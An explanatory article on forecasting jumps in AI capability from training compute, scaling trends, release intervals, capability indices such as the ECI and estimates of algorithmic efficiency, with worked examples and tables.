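# Forecasting AI capability jumps from compute and scaling trends in an era of short model cycles

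## What counts as a capability jump, and what a forecast of one is made from

A capability jump is an improvement in what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do that is larger than expected from the earlier trend and the normal scatter of models around it. Forecasters try to predict these jumps from what goes into a model, mainly the computing power and data its developer uses for training and the efficiency of the training methods. The models discussed here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. Their developers now release new ones every few weeks. Many are slightly better than the model before and a few are far better, and safety researchers and governments would like some warning of which to expect.

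### How developers make a model and measure it

Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and he thinks most other techniques harness the intelligence it produces. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant.

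Post-training is all the training that follows. Much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), lists solving science problems and writing code among the things a model learns at this stage. A reasoning model is one that has learned through RL to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Inference compute is the computation a model uses to produce each answer once it is in use, and a model often does better with more of it.

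Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For frontier language models (the most capable of their day), it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI.

Loss is the average error in predicting the next token. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next, then over $N$ tokens

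$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Some researchers prefer to quote perplexity, which is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss. Here the perplexity is 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both measures. Scores are hard to compare between developers because different tokenizers (the rules for cutting text into tokens) and data sets give different scores, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

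Developers measure loss on the base model, so it doesn't reflect the effect of RL, which is large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that had about equal loss after pretraining. The reasoning model o3 reached a capability score of 149, against 127 for GPT-4o. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's published figures, though the models were released almost three years apart.

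Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, to measure what a finished model can do. A single benchmark can distinguish models only within a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that the earliest GPT models would all score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable than its predecessor. On an easy benchmark, strong models all get nearly everything right, so their scores barely differ. A capability index covers a wider range by combining many benchmarks into one number per model. The most important index here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores about 162.

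### The forecasting chain

A forecast built from the ground up passes through six links, and it can fail at any of them.

1. The forecaster estimates the inputs: how much money, how many chips and how much data a developer will have. Investors can lose heart, or chips and electricity can run short.
2. From these comes effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. A run with five times the operations and methods three times as efficient has fifteen times the effective compute, and outsiders seldom know either factor for a new model.
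3. A scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier training runs, turns effective compute into a predicted loss. The fit belongs to the training recipe behind those runs, and a new recipe can shift the curve.
4. The forecaster translates loss into scores on tasks. GPT-4o and o3 show the difficulty, since two models with the same loss can score very differently after RL.
5. To say anything about next year, the forecaster projects performance over time. The past rate had causes, and those causes can weaken or strengthen.
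6. The last link is the release date. A developer can hold a finished model back for months, or decide against a public release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Few published forecasts cover all six. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) starts at the top, with investment, chips and power, and argues that capabilities follow from compute predictably enough to extrapolate. Ho and colleagues start near the bottom, fitting a line to the scores of frontier models and extending it three years, but they warn that this "naive" method doesn't account for what drives the trend.

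The short route avoids accumulating errors from the early links. But a forecaster who only extends a straight trend line can recognise a jump afterwards and cannot predict one, because a jump is a departure from that line. Advance warning has to come from earlier in the chain, for instance from knowledge that a developer is preparing an unusually large training run.

### A spike on one task, a step, and a change of slope

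People use the word "jump" for several different events, and they need different forecasts.

A model may improve sharply on one task while its general capability rises at the usual pace. The shape of the scoring curve alone can produce this. In the model that Ho and colleagues fit, a benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve as a model's capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. In units where the curve's slope parameter is one, if each model improves on the last by three units, a model six units below the benchmark's difficulty scores 0.2%, and the next three score 5%, 50% and 95%. Someone watching only this benchmark would report a breakthrough even though capability rose steadily. Forecasting the jump requires knowing how far current models are below the task's difficulty.

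In a step in general capability, the whole index rises above its trend line once, then continues at the old rate from the higher level. An unusually large model could cause this. The forecaster has to predict a particular event, and if the prediction is wrong, the error stays the same size from then on.

A trend break is a lasting change in the slope, so its consequences grow with time. It requires a cause that keeps operating. The arrival of reasoning models brought both a step and a trend break, which can be separated using Epoch AI's published figures for the ECI. Epoch AI fits one line to record-setting models without reasoning, which rises about 6 points a year, and another to record-setting reasoning models, which rises 14. On 12 September 2024, when o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher, or roughly nine months of progress at the older rate. By 3 December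 2026, the reasoning line had reached 168.8, while the older line would have been at about 147 if it had continued. The step accounts for less than 5 points of that 22-point gap, and the change in slope accounts for the rest.

That break is fairly well established. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, though all three lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and RL is easiest to apply. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, an index based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML.

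The date and size of the acceleration are less certain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated it to April 2024, before any reasoning model was on sale, and estimated a 90% increase in the rate of progress, whereas a rise from 6 to 14 points a year is an increase of well over 100%. The result also depends on whose models the line follows. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of notes begun in 2024) that the 2024 acceleration occurred only in OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models had a similar one only in late 2025.

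Any claim of a break therefore depends on choices that should be stated in advance. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes safety rules that take effect when AI progress speeds up. Its procedure is to quantify progress, establish the baseline trend, and then decide whether a given model breaks it, though this last step is harder than it sounds.

### One model above the line

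Suppose that an index rises 14 points a year and that models scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation of 2 points. (The 2-point figure is invented. The real one is somewhat smaller, since the thirteen reasoning models that define the ECI line all lie within about 2.2 points of it.) A model on the line scores 100. Four months later, its developer releases a successor, which should gain 14 × 4/12, or about 4.7 points, but gains 9.

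The successor is 4.3 points above the line, or just over two standard deviations. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, a given model lands that high by luck about 1.5% of the time. Among twenty releases, the chance that at least one does so is about one in four, which makes the result weaker evidence of a jump than it would be if there were only one release. The size of the deviation also depends on where the earlier model started. If the earlier model had been 2 points below the line, the same gain of 9 would put its successor only 2.3 points above the line.

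Even if luck is ruled out, two explanations fit the score of 109 equally well. Scores may have jumped by 4.3 points and then continued rising at the old rate of 14 points a year, or they may have started rising faster from the earlier model onward, at 9 points every four months, which is 27 a year. Each explanation has one adjustable number, which can always be set to match a single score, so later scores are needed to tell them apart.

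| Months after the earlier model | Expected score if it was luck | Expected score after a step | Expected score on a new slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 109.3 | 113.7 | 118.0 |
| 12 | 114.0 | 118.3 | 127.0 |
| 24 | 128.0 | 132.3 | 154.0 |

At eight months, the predictions from a one-time step and a new slope differ by 4.3 points, so one more model is at best weak evidence for either. At twelve months they differ by 8.7 points. Telling them apart takes longer in practice, because the size of the step and the new slope are both estimated from a noisy point. If the successor's true gain was anywhere from 7 to 11 points, the new slope could be anywhere from 21 to 33 points a year.

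Short release cycles make this worse. Over one month the expected gain is 1.2 points, less than the scatter, and a chance deviation of 2 points changes the apparent slope by 24 points a year. More frequent releases give more data, but each pair of consecutive models provides very little information about the trend.

Something close to this happened in April 2026, when Mythos Preview scored well above the trend line through Anthropic's earlier models on the company's own version of the ECI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay from that year, reports Anthropic's estimates of the change in slope. If the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it is placed one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Anthropic said it did not know whether the trend would continue. Opus 4.7,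 announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old line. That is some evidence for a step, though according to the essay Opus 4.7 also belonged to a smaller class of model.

A one-time step can also be spread over several releases and look like a steeper trend until it ends. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw replies that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and may have been applying the accumulated research all at once. If so, the faster decline will end once OpenAI has applied all of that research.

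### How large, when, and which ability

A forecast of size is the easiest kind to state. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model released on 3 December 2026 runs from 165.2 to 175.0. This forecast is usable but wide. The interval covers about eight months of progress at the current rate, so a model could be several months ahead of the trend and still fall inside it.

Timing is a separate problem, because the trend line rises smoothly while the record rises only when a new model beats it. Claude Fable 5 set the record on 9 June 2026. No later model had beaten it in the data Epoch AI collected on 1 September, by which time the trend line had climbed more than 3 points. A forecaster could be right about the rate of progress and still be wrong about every release. Delay also makes a jump look smaller. If a developer holds back a finished model for three months, the model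 falls 3.5 points relative to the trend line, even though it hasn't changed. Conversely, Epoch AI warns that more frequent releases can mechanically look like faster progress.

Neither kind of forecast can be used to predict which ability will arrive. When OpenAI published its loss figures beside the milestones its models had reached, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, remarked in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the scale. Epoch AI accepted a version of this limit in *AI in 2030*, writing that extrapolation works for tasks on which models already show some progress but is of little use for the rest. Its example of a task with no such progress was proving a substantive new mathematical theorem without help. Fourteen months later, gw mentioned in passing, as common knowledge, that an OpenAI model had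 solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

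## How often new models appear and what sets the interval

Estimates of the release interval, the time between one notable model and the next, differ widely. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a chart, widely shared in September, on which OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. In the same week, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put the interval at 44 days since April, a third of what it had been, according to 财闻's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026).

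### Reconciling the counts

These figures agree better than they seem to, because the chart pools two companies' releases into one sequence, whereas Nikkei measured how long each of nine companies (five American and four Chinese) takes to update its own high-performance models. If $k$ companies each release a model every $T$ days, a new model appears every $T/k$ days on average. Two companies on a 44-day cycle would produce a model every 22 days, close to the chart's 18. Nikkei's earlier figure must have been about 132 days, which would mean a model every 66 days from two companies, close to the chart's 73.

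A recount also supports the first and last values on the chart. An interval of 73 days means five releases a year, and 2023 has five obvious candidates: Claude, GPT-4, Claude 2, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. Adding GPT-3.5 Turbo shortens the interval to 61 days. For 2026, 新智元 counted eight flagships from Anthropic and six from OpenAI in the first 265 days, or one every 19 days.

Other counts define a release differently. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, pools the flagship models of seven developers and finds that the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in the first half of 2026. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) leaves out minor updates and counts six releases a year for Anthropic and five for OpenAI. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* has the broadest count, with a release every 4.3 days in 2025. Dividing the pooled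 counts equally among the companies brings most of these numbers closer together.

| Count | Releases included | Interval as published | Interval per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart in 新智元 | OpenAI and Anthropic, pooled, 2026 | 18 days | 36 days |
| Nikkei, in 财闻 | Nine companies, each on its own, since April 2026 | 44 days | 44 days |
| Segreto | Seven companies, pooled, first half of 2026 | 8 days | 56 days |
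| SwiftAlerts | Anthropic and OpenAI separately, year to June 2026 | 6 and 5 a year | 61 and 73 days |

None of this shows whether developers replace their best model sooner or just sell more kinds of model. OpenAI does replace its best model sooner, based on the list of its models kept by the tracking site endoflife.date. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025, by way of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, OpenAI took an average of 175 days to replace its leading model. From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it took an average of 67 days. This recount leaves out GPT-5.3, which OpenAI released only in coding and chat versions. The interval had already shortened by late 2025. In 2026 the gaps between leading models were 49, 77, 56 and 75 days, with no sign of further shortening.

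The interval is nearly the same for Anthropic's Opus models. Five successors to Opus 4.5 came out between November 2025 and September 2026, at intervals of 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days. 新智元 calculates that Anthropic went from releasing a model every 46 days in the first half of 2026 to one every 26 days in the second. The Opus line didn't speed up to match, so most of that change must come from the other lines Anthropic now sells.

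Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, reposted the chart and predicted that a new model would appear every day by early 2027. Over the next eight weeks, OpenAI added general-purpose language models to its API on three dates.

Most releases don't advance the frontier. Only 27 of the models Keenable tracks took the outright lead on benchmarks. On the ECI, 13 reasoning models set a record in the 635 days from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, an average of one every 53 days.

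### What a release contains

A model with a new name or version number may be a new base model, which requires a full pretraining run, or an old base model that the developer has given more RL or put through all of post-training again. Some releases are smaller models, which developers often make by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Others are later checkpoints, versions of a model saved after a little more training. These differ greatly in cost, and a forecast based on pretraining compute applies directly only to new base models.

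In July 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, which has the same structure and size as the preview version and differs only in its post-training, according to IT之家's *70天超10款模型* (2026). With the new post-training, the model scores 154.4 on the ECI, about five points higher than the 149.2 that DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro scored in April. The general trend would have produced a gain of about four points over those three months.

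American developers seldom disclose as much. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes on one day in July, which scored 161.1 (Sol), 158.9 (Terra) and 156.2 (Luna). Whether OpenAI distilled the smaller two from Sol is unknown. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and OpenAI called it the result of years of research and major investment. In IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), Noah Faro, technical lead at the start-up Farsight, contrasted Astra with most of that week's other releases, which he described as upgrades of existing models. His reading is plausible, though he is an outsider.

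GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース13選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, reports that the update kept the same price and scored 6.4 percentage points higher on a coding benchmark. OpenAI also changes models without renaming them, so a count of model names leaves out some updates. In February 2026, for example, it replaced GPT-5.2 Instant with a version that it said had better style and quality.

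Two names in the Claude series can refer to one model. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of a single new model, one for general use and one with restricted access. New releases also don't always extend the company's capability frontier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 presents it as an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6 that does not. Anthropic (2026) says in identical words of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 that it pretrained the model on large, diverse datasets and then post-trained it substantially. This doesn't make clear whether the three have separate base models, or whether Opus 5.5 has the same base as Opus 5.

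There is some evidence of the pretraining run behind Gemini 4. Google had begun what 新智元 calls its most ambitious pretraining yet by July 2026, and it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. The base model behind the cheaper Gemini Flash models is harder to identify. Google moved Flash from version 3.5 to 3.8 between 19 May and 2 September, and Faro's remark about upgrades would apply to 3.8.

### Training runs and post-training

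The duration of a training run follows from four numbers:

$$t = \frac{C}{n \times p \times u}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, $n$ the number of chips, $p$ each chip's peak operations per second, and $u$ the fraction of that peak the run achieves. In a worked example, Epoch AI takes $p$ as about $10^{15}$ for Nvidia's H100 chip and $u$ as 30%. A run of $10^{26}$ operations would take 39 days on 100,000 such chips, roughly the number in the first stage of xAI's Colossus data centre.

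Developers work on several models at once, so they could release one every few weeks even if each training run took several months. If a model takes eight months from plan to release and the developer finishes one every two months, four are under way at any time. The interval between releases can therefore shrink even if each model takes as long as before. Because the work overlaps, a model released today also reflects decisions about compute and methods made well before its predecessor came out.

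Post-training is quicker to repeat than pretraining. DeepSeek released a new version of V4-Flash about three months after the preview. The week between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol is too short for even a full round of post-training, so OpenAI must have done much of the second model's training before it released the first.

### Chips and data centres

A new generation of chips raises $p$, which lets a developer finish the same run sooner or do a larger run in the same time. Software takes time to exploit new hardware. According to SwiftAlerts, FlashAttention-4, a routine for one step of a language model's computation, reached 71% utilisation on Nvidia's B200 chip in March 2026. Software improvements like this can arrive between chip generations, but a large increase in $n$ requires construction.

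Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year of lead time, which is the time from planning a project to deploying the resulting model. It based the estimate on what the developer would have to buy or build at each level of investment.

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
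| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investment grows by a factor of 10,000 from the top row to the bottom, and lead time grows by four to five years.

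The argument also depends on how investors behave. Epoch AI expects them to fund growth in stages, because returns are uncertain and a failed thousandfold increase would be ruinous. They would fund one stage, wait for the resulting models to earn money, and then decide on the next. As each stage takes longer to build, investors wait longer for that evidence. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI made the estimate, and that figure was growing 2.2-fold a year. Extrapolating that growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times delay it to about 2035.

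The one-year figure is rough. Epoch AI ends its discussion by treating eight months per tenfold increase as standard and four months as plausible. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years is normal, while Meta's Hyperion site will take four or five years. The estimate also applies to a company's total compute. A developer can keep growing its largest training run fivefold a year, the recent rate, for a year or two by giving training a larger share of that total.

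A company's compute grows 2.2-fold a year, which is only about 14% in two months, the usual time between one leading model and its successor. Most successive models must therefore run on nearly the same hardware. A large step in compute has to come from a new site, which is visible years ahead, or from concentrating existing chips on one run, which may not be visible at all.

### Competition and government review

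Rivals affect a model's exact release date. In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta and Google followed on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, told CNBC that the timing was no coincidence. Faro said companies can guess what competitors are preparing partly from how much cloud computing capacity is available. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that everyone was iterating faster, but attributed part of the rush to people returning from their summer holidays.

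Governments have mostly delayed releases. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview while it waited for the US government to agree to a broad release, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after it had already launched them. OpenAI also gave its own reasons for going slowly with GPT-5.6 Sol. It cited a "step change in capabilities" and the limits of benchmark thresholds as a guide to misuse.

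Siegler (2026) reported in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that by August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release, and OpenAI had paused development of some models over safety concerns. GPT-6 Astra came out fifteen days after he wrote that the frontier looked "sort of paused".

### What short intervals do to measurement

At 14 ECI points a year, the expected gain is 2.8 points over 73 days, 1.7 over 44 days and 0.7 over 18 days. The index can't resolve gains this small between two models. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, an error of about 3 points either way. For the difference between two such models the error is about 4.5 points if their errors are independent, and the trend needs 118 days to climb that far. (The errors are probably not fully independent, since the models take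 many of the same tests, so the true figure may be better.)

Anthropic's Opus models show what happens when someone reads a trend from consecutive releases anyway.

| Model | Days since the previous Opus | Gain in ECI points | Gain expected at 14 a year | Gain as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 73 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 25 |
| Opus 4.7 | 70 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 42 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 16 |
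| Opus 5 | 57 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 25 |

Anthropic's line rose 11.6 points over 242 days, or about 17.5 a year, but so unevenly that an observer could have concluded in April 2026 that the company had stalled and in July that it was improving rapidly. The Flash models are just as erratic. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.3 points lower than the version before it, and 3.7 Flash, released 23 days later, scored 3.0 points higher.

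Frequent releases can hide a real jump. If a developer spreads a 5-point advance over five releases, 18 days apart, each model gains 1.7 points instead of the 0.7 expected from the trend, and no single comparison between successive models looks unusual. After 90 days the total gain is 8.5 points instead of 3.5, an excess only slightly larger than the error in comparing two models.

Shorter release intervals can also make progress appear to accelerate, partly because the newest public model is less out of date. Its average age falls from 36 days with a release every 73 days to 9 days with a release every 18 days. This change raises the public frontier by about a point even if the laboratories progress at the same rate as before.

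Luck also matters, because the record goes to the best model released so far. With the 2-point scatter assumed in the earlier example, the best of five models released at about the same time will score 2.3 points above the trend line on average, which is two months of progress. Both effects grow while the release rate is rising, which makes the line through the record-setting models steeper, and they stop growing once the rate settles.

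### Internal models and release dates

Developers have working models before the public does, but the gap varies and outsiders can rarely measure it. According to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026), Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon only to trusted cyber defenders, then opened it to paying customers 13 days later. Mythos 5 went to selected users and never had a general release.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks and drew on performance data for unreleased models (凤凰网科技, *研究称Anthropic模型改进速度接近翻倍，AI加速自身发展*, 2026). Anthropic had the right to redact the public version. It removed material including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts of future models (吴, *研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升*, 2026). METR thought the public version lacked most of the evidence that would best help readers judge its conclusions.

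A change in the delay between building a model and releasing it alters the slope of the public trend line, whereas a constant delay only shifts the line and would do a forecaster little harm. Suppose a developer's internal models gain a steady 14 points a year, and the developer cuts the delay from six months to one over a year. Its public models then cover seventeen months of internal progress in twelve, and their scores rise by almost 20 points. If government review lengthens the delay again, public scores will rise more slowly than internal ones.

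A model's release date can be ambiguous. For GPT-4 Turbo, endoflife.date gives 6 November 2023, the day OpenAI announced it, while Epoch AI's table gives 25 January 2024. At the current rate of progress, that 80-day difference would amount to 3 points.

Capability can also increase after release, when users find better ways to run a model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles meant to test reasoning rather than memory, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% inside a particular software framework. A chart of capability by release date would show both scores at 3 September 2026.

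## The inputs: training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency

Developers of closed models seldom disclose how much computation went into them, so outsiders have to estimate it. The reason for the secrecy is competition, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed its figures, which were lower than outsiders had thought.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

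A forecaster who knows a training run's hardware and duration can calculate its compute by rearranging the earlier formula for the run's length.

A forecaster who knows the model's size can count the arithmetic instead. For each token of text, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model): two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens,

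$$C \approx 6ND$$

Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on any one token. For these models, $N$ is the number of active parameters.

Developers of open models usually publish the parameter count and the number of training tokens. For closed models, forecasters have to estimate both from indirect evidence. Vladimir Nesov, who posts compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, did this for Anthropic's Opus 4 models in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. He inferred about 650 billion active parameters from Anthropic's profit margin on running the model and an assumption about how fully its chips are occupied. He then assumed 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens in total. At six operations per parameter per token, this gave his guess of $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations for training.

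After Anthropic's announcement, Nesov lowered the size to about 450 billion parameters and the ratio to 60 tokens per parameter, which gives $7 \times 10^{25}$, a quarter of his earlier estimate. The result is especially sensitive to size because this method calculates the number of tokens as a multiple of the number of parameters. A model that is really 30% smaller than supposed therefore has about half the compute. Nesov also now thinks that Anthropic trained in 16-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 chip does about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit, so the total for the same chips running for the same time depends on which format is assumed. He had no separate evidence for any of these new values and chose a combination that would bring the total down.

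Epoch AI's trend for the top five language models of each period has training compute growing fivefold a year, or about 10,000-fold since 2020. The growth comes from using more chips, running them for longer and buying better ones. The cost of training has grown more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year, which implies that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before. This is close to Epoch AI's separate figure for chips, which is that performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023.

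### Anthropic's lower figures

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took considerably less. Anthropic co-founders Kaplan and Sam McCandlish disclosed this on 4 December, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The statement covers some models that advanced the frontier, and McCandlish confirmed that the totals include RL. Both said that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses.

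The word "most" allows for larger exceptions. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 having used more than $10^{26}$. If so, the largest runs may still be growing at roughly the old rate.

A training run of $10^{26}$ operations is small relative to the computing capacity the industry now owns. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips and could complete the run in under three days at 30% utilisation. At an assumed rental price of $2 per H100 per hour, the run would cost about $185 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and the infrastructure behind it between July and September 2026.

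Most of that money must instead go to experiments, synthetic data, RL and serving customers. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But according to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding $10^{26}$ operations in any one run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research.

How much public compute estimates distort forecasts depends on whether they were always too high or have become so. If they were always four times too high, the growth rate is still right. The curve of capability against compute shifts sideways, and a forecaster whose estimates stay four times too high makes the same predictions as one using correct figures.

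Suppose instead that the compute estimates were right in 2023 but four times too high by 2026. Fivefold annual growth would multiply compute by 125 over three years, but the true increase would be 31-fold, or about 3.1-fold a year. The models are as capable as before, so better methods must have contributed more. A forecaster who had estimated the efficiency gain at threefold a year would have to raise that to nearly fivefold. This would barely change a forecast that continues both trends, but it would substantially change one that assumes a chip shortage, because less of the past progress came from adding chips.

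Forecasters who hope for advance warning are the most affected. They expected an unusually large training run to signal a coming jump, but a strong model can evidently come from a run of ordinary size. Outsiders could also miss a large run, since a company that spends $10 billion a quarter on compute could pay for a run ten times larger than $10^{26}$ FLOP without building anything.

Regulators have the same difficulty. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations to identify frontier models, and since June Anthropic has recommended lowering it to $10^{25}$. backslashN thought the problem was worse for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because the compute that would escape monitoring may already be enough.

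### What algorithmic efficiency means

On a graph of capability against training compute, a better training method shifts the curve to the left, because the same capability needs less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress by the size of this shift. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write it as a function of compute. If an old method needs compute $C$ to reach some performance and a new method needs $C/f(C)$, the gain is $f(C)$. This form is useful because the gain can differ between small and large runs.

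"Algorithmic" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary use. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data and training techniques, so cleaning the training text alone counts as algorithmic progress.

For some years the standard estimate of gains in algorithmic efficiency came from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected results from hundreds of language models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of publication date from those of model size and data. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8-fold a year (1.8-fold to 5.3-fold across the interval), and the total gain over the period was about 22,000-fold.

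The weakness is that newer models were also larger, which makes it hard to separate the two effects statistically. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might cut the total by about a factor of ten.

Ho and colleagues took a different route in December 2025, using capability scores that combine many benchmarks. They suppose that a model's score $S$ depends on its training compute as

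$$S = k \ln C + b$$

where $k$ measures how much capability extra compute buys and $b$ measures the quality of the method. To find $k$ they used Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, three families of four models each. Within a family the models share a recipe and differ in size, so the slope reflects compute alone. The average was 0.168. They then held $k$ at that value, worked out $b$ for models at the frontier, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is

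$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The estimated annual gain is most sensitive to $k$, which is in the denominator of an exponent and is determined by twelve models from one company. LLaMA 2 has a $k$ of 0.20, which leads to a fourfold gain a year, while LLaMA 3.1 has a $k$ of 0.12, which leads to a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. The full range of estimates runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

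The estimate also depends on which models the trend line is fitted to. Fitting it to the models with the best methods, rather than the most capable models, gives a central estimate of ninefold, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold. The two groups differ because a developer can reach the frontier by spending heavily on older methods.

Errors in public compute estimates directly affect $b$. If a forecaster overestimates a model's compute by a factor of four, $b$ will be too low by $0.168 \times \ln 4$, or 0.23, which is about nine months of algorithmic progress. An error of this size would make Anthropic's models look much less efficient than they are.

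The sixfold figure also covers more than pretraining. Ho and colleagues scored finished models, including reasoning models, so part of the gain comes from RL and from computation at answer time. Their central estimate is that better methods, with compute held constant, add about 0.3 units of capability a year, slightly over half of the frontier's total gain of 0.55. Kaplan goes further, saying that algorithmic progress has dominated. If compute grew 3.1-fold a year rather than fivefold, the same arithmetic would raise the algorithmic share to about two thirds, so the two positions may be closer than they sound.

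### Better data or better models

Patel and Han tried to measure how much of the gain in pretraining comes from better text and how much from better model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published model recipe and one public text dataset, then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while UltraFineWeb is a far larger scrape filtered by a trained classifier to keep the useful pages.

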